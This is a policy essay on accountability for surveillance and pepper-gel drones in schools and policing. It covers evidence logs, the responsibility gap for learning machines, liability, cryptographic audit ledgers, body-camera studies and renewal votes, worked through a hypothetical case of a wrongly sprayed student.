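Setting up several armed systems to check one another is also dangerous, because the first has no rivals until the others are ready. A government strong enough to build this arrangement would give up its own advantage by completing it. For police machines, a more modest version seems much more practical. The police would keep their drones, and an independent, unarmed body would have its own sensors and the power to ground the drones. This body could not start a battle, and if it grounded them wrongly, officers could still respond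 on foot.

When the law is oppressive, systems that enforce the same law will not correct each other, because each will classify the others' oppressive acts as lawful. They could do so only if some enforced different laws, such as those of another country or an international court. Few states would let a foreign body ground their police drones, and the states that most need restraint would be the least likely to agree. Citizens of a democracy, however, can limit what the system is physically able to do while they still have a say. For example, a gunshot sensor that can't identify anyone would be of little use to a later government that wanted to control them.

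## Making someone answerable for each intervention

Suppose a school has pepper-gel drones like those at Deltona. A teacher sees Daniel, who is 14, walking towards the drama room with a toy pistol. She thinks it is real and presses the alarm. A pilot in another state flies a drone to him and orders him to drop the gun. Daniel is wearing headphones and keeps walking, so the pilot sprays him in the face. Two minutes later the school's police officer picks up the toy. Nobody has misused the system or wished Daniel harm, but several people now owe him something.

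### From the corridor to the investigation

Evidence can start to disappear within days. The school's cameras may record over old footage, and the company that holds the drone's video has the most to lose from it. Firing the gel should automatically lock all recordings from the previous hour and send a copy to a body outside the school and the company. A school district official should confirm the same day that the copy has arrived. To discourage the company from benefiting by losing a recording, the contract can also provide that investigators will presume any recording it loses would have counted against it.

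Daniel knows a drone sprayed him, but not why. Within a day, the district should tell him and his parents what set off the alarm, who decided to spray him, what data exist about him and how to complain. Telling people matters even more when they can't see the intervention. If an operator had instead followed him on the cameras for ten minutes and decided he was harmless, Daniel would never have found out on his own. Police sometimes have good reason to delay telling a suspect, but every delay needs an end date.

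The investigator should be independent of the school, the company and the police. Maryland already has such an official, the inspector general for education, who investigated the crisp packet case in Baltimore County. In Daniel's case, the investigator would compare what the pilot could see with the conditions for using force that the school had agreed to beforehand. If those conditions required a visible attack, the pilot broke them. The investigator should also ask why nobody reached the school's officer, who was two minutes away, and why the pilot did not notice the headphones.

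People answer such questions more openly if the answers can't be used to punish them. International rules on air accidents therefore separate the safety investigation from any process that assigns blame. The drawback is that if a pilot admits a serious fault to the safety investigator, anyone considering disciplining him will have to establish the fault separately.

Meanwhile, false statements about Daniel are spreading. The police dispatch log may describe an armed student, and his school file may mention a weapon. The company may have stored his picture with the label "gun", and training on it could make the next version of its software repeat the mistake. Each organization should correct its own records, and the operator should send the correction to everyone who received the alert. European data protection law gives people a general right to have inaccurate data about them corrected,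 but the United States has no federal law that broad. Deleting the errors entirely would destroy evidence that Daniel needs for his claim, so the investigator should keep the originals in a sealed file while everyone else corrects their working copies.

### Whether anyone is responsible for a learning machine

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that when a learning machine does harm, there may be nobody we can fairly hold responsible. He starts from the principle that people answer only for what they can control. A man who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible instead.

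A machine that keeps learning after its sale fits neither case. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to gallop to save battery power, and then runs into a child. Its maker did not program the gallop and could not have predicted it, and the child's parents only switched the robot on. Matthias argues that machines that learn by trial and error will inevitably make such errors, but that society can't do without these machines.

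In *Killer robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering. Its programmers are not to blame if they warned the buyer of the risk, or if the machine made choices they could neither predict nor control. The commanding officer is not to blame either, because the officer did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless unless it could suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because we owe it even to our enemies that someone can be held responsible for their deaths.

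This argument does not fit Daniel's case well, because a human pilot chose to spray him and could have waited. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, point out that Sparrow's dilemma concerns only machines that choose their own ends but cannot suffer. No military robot at the time was of this kind. But Sparrow also noted that a pilot who makes the final decision may depend on a computer's interpretation of the scene. If software had outlined the toy in red and labelled it a rifle, Daniel's pilot would have a better excuse, and the software's maker might truthfully say that nobody could have predicted that error.

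Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of high standing publicly accept responsibility in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do, as a condition of holding a prestigious office. They call this "blank check" responsibility, and argue that the person's informed consent distinguishes it from scapegoating. They do not endorse the weapons themselves. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also thinks responsibility can be assigned, but through the military chain of command.

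Accepting responsibility doesn't make an official guilty if an unforeseeable fault later injures Daniel. But most of what Daniel needs doesn't depend on anyone's guilt. He needs somebody who must explain what happened, pay him and prevent it from happening again. Matthias mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is. Employers often have to pay for injuries their employees cause, and keepers of dangerous animals may have to pay even if they were careful. A maker that knows its software will make unpredictable mistakes can foresee that some of them will hurt people.

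The operator should therefore answer for every use of force, and the maker for defects in the software and for dangers it failed to disclose. A named official, such as the district's superintendent, should answer for the decision to buy the system and keep it running. She must have the power to shut it down, because otherwise she would only take the blame for other people's decisions. A pilot who breaks the agreed conditions should still answer for doing so.

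### Paying Daniel and suspending the gel

The operator should pay Daniel first, without requiring him to prove that anyone was careless, and then recover a share from the maker or the school if either was at fault. Otherwise his parents might have to sue all of them while each blamed the others.

Claims for damages against officials are difficult to win in the United States because qualified immunity protects officials unless they violated a clearly established right, and few precedents involve drones. In *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), however, the US Supreme Court refused this immunity to guards at a privately run prison, so a private drone company may not get it either. The European Union's new product liability rules, which cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, treat software as a product. An injured person must show that the software was defective, but not that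 its maker was negligent.

The named official should suspend use of the gel on the day of the incident in every school under her control that uses the same software or instructions. She should also warn other districts. The alarms, sirens and door locks can keep working, since a fault in one part of the system doesn't justify removing all protection. Someone other than the operator should decide when the gel may be used again.

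Operators sometimes suspend a system on their own initiative. Essex Police paused live facial recognition in March 2026, according to Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*. A study the force had commissioned found that the software performed significantly differently for black people. At a threshold that prevented false matches of black people, it missed more of the wanted people who were not black.

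### What the log must hold

Mustafa and Husain, who tested AI on police videos, propose three conditions for using AI-generated police records. A reader must be able to trace each claim to the footage, failures must be visible, and people must be able to contest the records. The researchers did not test whether people could do any of this.

For Daniel, the log should let a stranger reconstruct the decision without relying on the pilot's memory. With every time taken from the same clock, it should hold:

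- the alarm, with the name of whoever pressed it and anything she said;
- the software's output, with its confidence score, the threshold and the version in use;
- the video as the pilot saw it, including any delay and any labels that the software added;
- each person's decision, including any doubts or cancellations;
- the warnings that the pilot gave and the milder responses that he tried or skipped;
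- the time and amount of the spray, and the time when medical help arrived;
- the name of everyone who has since opened, copied or changed the record.

The log must record the software's version and threshold so that someone can run it again on the same images and see whether it repeats the mistake. It must also include alerts that led to nothing, because nobody can calculate an error rate from the mistakes alone. But a detailed log of harmless people would itself be a surveillance record, so for those alerts the operator could soon delete the pictures and keep only the time, the score and the outcome.

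An AI-written summary can't replace the recording. The systems in Mustafa and Husain's test often confused the speakers, and a summary with that error could attribute a police officer's threat to Daniel.

### Checking secret surveillance from outside

Daniel's parents can read his log and complain, but people under secret surveillance usually don't know that a log exists. In the United States, a judge can order a technology company to give the police a suspect's data without telling him, and can seal the order. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes how seals meant to be temporary often become permanent because courts forget them. It also cites a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, who forged judges' signatures to spy on a love interest for about a year.

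Their remedy uses a public ledger to which courts, police and companies can add entries but from which nobody can delete them.

1. A judge who signs an order posts a cryptographic commitment to it. This is a string computed from the order and a secret random number. It reveals nothing about the order, but the judge can't later pass off a different order as the original.
2. The police post a commitment to their request for data, with a "zero-knowledge argument". This is a proof that the request matches an order on the ledger, and it reveals nothing else about either document.
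3. The company posts a commitment to the data it supplied, and a proof that it supplied only what the order and the request covered.
4. When the seal expires, the judge publishes the order and the random number. Anyone can then recompute the string and check that it matches.

One well-known method, the Pedersen commitment, computes

c = gᵐhʳ mod p,

where m is the order turned into a number, r is the secret random number, and g, h and p are public. For any order there is some value of r that would give the same c, so c alone does not reveal which order the judge signed. To substitute another order, the judge would have to find a value of r that fits it. With suitably large numbers, nobody knows how to do this on an ordinary computer in a practical time.

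The courts could also publish totals without revealing any judge's figures. A judge who has issued seven orders would split the number into twelve random-looking shares that add up to seven, and send one share to each of twelve appeals courts. The courts' computers would work out the national total together. The judge's figure would stay secret as long as at least one of the twelve courts remained secure. Frankle and colleagues tested their methods and found them fast enough for the whole federal judiciary, which has about 900 judges.

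The Brooklyn prosecutor could not have produced a valid proof, because no judge had posted an order that matched her request. But a ledger shows only that its entries agree with each other. If the police and a company colluded, they could post nothing. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge this, and rely on judges to check the ledger when the police present the data as evidence in court. That would not catch surveillance never meant to produce evidence. The ledger also can't show that an order was justified, because the entries would agree even if a judge approved every request.

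School drones need only a simple version. If the system posted a cryptographic commitment to Daniel's log within a minute of the spraying, investigators could detect any later change the company made to the log, and nobody would have to publish a video of a child in pain.

### Whether recording changes how police behave

A reliable record might also prevent some wrongful interventions, if people behave better when they know others can check what they did. The best evidence comes from studies of police body cameras, and it is mixed. In an early randomized trial in Rialto, California, Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland (2015) found that officers used force about half as often on shifts with cameras. But the trial recorded only 25 uses of force, so a few incidents could have changed the result a lot. Mustafa and Husain report that in a year-long trial in London, teams with cameras received 33% fewer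 allegations per officer.

A much larger trial in Washington, with more than 2,000 officers, found no detectable effect on use of force or complaints (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019). Lum and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 studies and found no clear or consistent effect on most of the behaviour measured.

Cameras may make little difference when officers decide what to record. In a 2016 analysis of several trials, Ariel and colleagues found that force fell where officers followed the rules on recording and rose where they used discretion. They had not randomly assigned officers to follow or ignore the rules, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, a drone can record from the moment it leaves its box, and there is no good reason to let the pilot turn the recording off.

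Someone also has to watch the footage. In the London trial, 814 officers made 48,281 recordings totalling 12,212 hours. One person watching for 40 hours a week would need nearly six years to see them all. Officers also said that prosecutors and investigators were often unable to view the footage. Reviewing a small random sample would at least mean that any encounter might be checked. Even if recording changed nobody's behaviour, it would give someone like Daniel evidence.

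### Two studies of AI in policing

AI could help review the footage, but someone would then have to answer for its mistakes too. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that holding someone answerable is much harder with general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, than with software built for one task. Their preprint makes a conceptual argument, presents no new data, and had not been peer-reviewed when published.

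Researchers can measure a gun detector's errors because it is either right or wrong about an object. A summary of a witness's statement is harder to check because it has no single correct version and can mislead by omission. Relins and Birks argue that a reviewer can verify such a summary only by repeating the analysis, which removes the saving that justified using AI. The model may also give convincing reasons that have little to do with how it reached its answer. If a model had told Daniel's pilot "armed male ignoring commands" instead of showing a score of 62%, the pilot would not have seen how uncertain the identification was.

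They recommend pausing operational uses of general-purpose AI in policing until researchers have evidence about each task, after which an independent regulator should decide which uses to permit. Their argument about reviewers seems too strong for some tasks, because checking a quotation against a recording is much quicker than finding it. The argument is more persuasive for assessments of how dangerous someone is, which are hard to check.

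At a one-day workshop in Britain, Jorgensen and colleagues asked people with a stake in policing which uses of AI they would accept. The participants were 15 people from the police, 11 community representatives and four academics. Working in small groups, they classed 13 uses as low risk, medium risk or unacceptable, paying particular attention to racial bias. They filled in 76 worksheets, some of which gave no rating.

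All four groups that rated software for predicting reoffending called it unacceptable, and they objected to the idea itself rather than to how the police used it. All three groups that rated live facial recognition called it medium risk, and participants wanted the police to use it only for serious crimes. The paper's description of participants as "rejecting only three use cases outright" overstates their agreement, since three of five groups rejected AI advice on whether to continue an investigation and only two of five rejected software that predicts who will become a victim.

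The organizers recruited largely through people already working with the police on racial equality, so those who refuse to work with the police were missing. Every group considered the uses in the same order, so fatigue or earlier discussions may have influenced later ratings. Jorgensen and colleagues warn against citing their results as community endorsement of any technology.

The workshop method may be more useful than the British ratings, which would not apply to American schools because most British police officers don't carry guns. Participants kept asking whether a tool works, whether it brings a real benefit and whether everyone would share in that benefit. A school district could hold a similar workshop before buying drones, and should invite pupils, since one participant complained that young people were missing from this one.

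### What a clean record can prove

A company may answer these worries by pointing out that its drones have never sprayed the wrong person, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many times they have sprayed anyone. If a share p of uses would be wrongful in the long run, and uses are independent, the probability of n uses without a wrongful one is (1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. If the true rate were higher, a record this clean would occur less than one time in 20. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n unless n is small.

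| Uses without a wrongful one | 95% upper limit on the wrongful share |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After ten clean uses, the company can't rule out that a quarter of its sprayings would be wrongful. It needs about 300 clean uses to support a claim that the rate is below 1%. If one of those 300 were wrongful, the highest rate it couldn't rule out would rise to about 1.6%, and it would need about 475 uses in total, with no further mistakes, to bring that back below 1%. These figures assume that investigators recognize every wrongful use. If they recognized only half, the company would need about 600 apparently clean uses to support the same claim.

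School shootings are far too rare to provide such numbers. The United States has about 100,000 public schools. If 40 of them had a shooting each year, an average school would have one every 2,500 years. Nine schools with drones would together have one about every 280 years, and would need over 80,000 years to collect 300 justified uses. Even with drones in every public school, collecting that many would take more than seven years, during which the company would probably change its software and pilots several times.

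Counting years without a wrongful spraying is more practical, because cases like Daniel's happen on ordinary days. The same rule applies approximately. If nine schools each have one clean year, the upper limit is 3/9, or one wrongful spraying per school every three years, which is too high to be reassuring. If a hundred schools each have three clean years, the limit falls to one per school per century. But a clean year may mean only that nobody pressed the alarm, so the company should also report how many alarms it handled.

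Drills can add evidence about how often pilots make mistakes. Actors could carry toys, phones and umbrellas through different schools while pilots decide whether to fire at them with a drone loaded with water. Three hundred drills without an error would support an error rate below 1% in drills, provided they involved different pilots and situations, since repeating one scene with the same pilot would reveal little about other scenes. Pilots who suspect a drill may also be calmer than they would be during a real alarm, so the error rate in real alarms could be higher.

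### Expiry dates, renewal votes and shutdown

Since a school board can't wait for conclusive evidence, it should approve the drones for a limited time, perhaps two years. Permission would end unless the board voted to renew it, so supporters would need a majority to keep the system, rather than opponents needing one to stop it.

Renewal votes can become a formality. From 2005, Britain's control orders allowed ministers to restrict where terrorism suspects lived and whom they met, without a criminal conviction. Parliament had to renew the power every year, and did so until a new law replaced it in 2011. But expiry dates do sometimes end a power. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which the US government had used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, lapsed in March 2020 because Congress did not agree on renewing it.

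A board will judge better if an independent reviewer first publishes the number of alarms, launches and sprayings, the result of every investigation, and the upper limit on the error rate. Members should also ask whether locks or more staff would now protect pupils just as well. An operator could illegally keep using the drones after permission ended, so spraying the gel could require a digital key that an outside body renews each term. A clerical error might then disable the gel during an attack, so the siren and lights should work without the key.

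The conditions for stopping should be in the contract before the first drone arrives, because the operator will dispute them after an accident. A wrongful use or a missing log should suspend use of the gel immediately. So should a new software version that has not been independently tested. Relins and Birks make the same point about general-purpose models, since approval of one version is not evidence about the next. The district should end the contract if the operator conceals an error, uses the cameras for an unapproved purpose, or injures a second pupil through a fault it claimed to have fixed.

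Shutting the system down also takes preparation. Someone has to remove the gel, recover the recordings that injured people still need and confirm that the company has deleted the rest. The school should know beforehand how it would protect pupils without the drones, because a board with no alternative will find it hard to vote against renewal.
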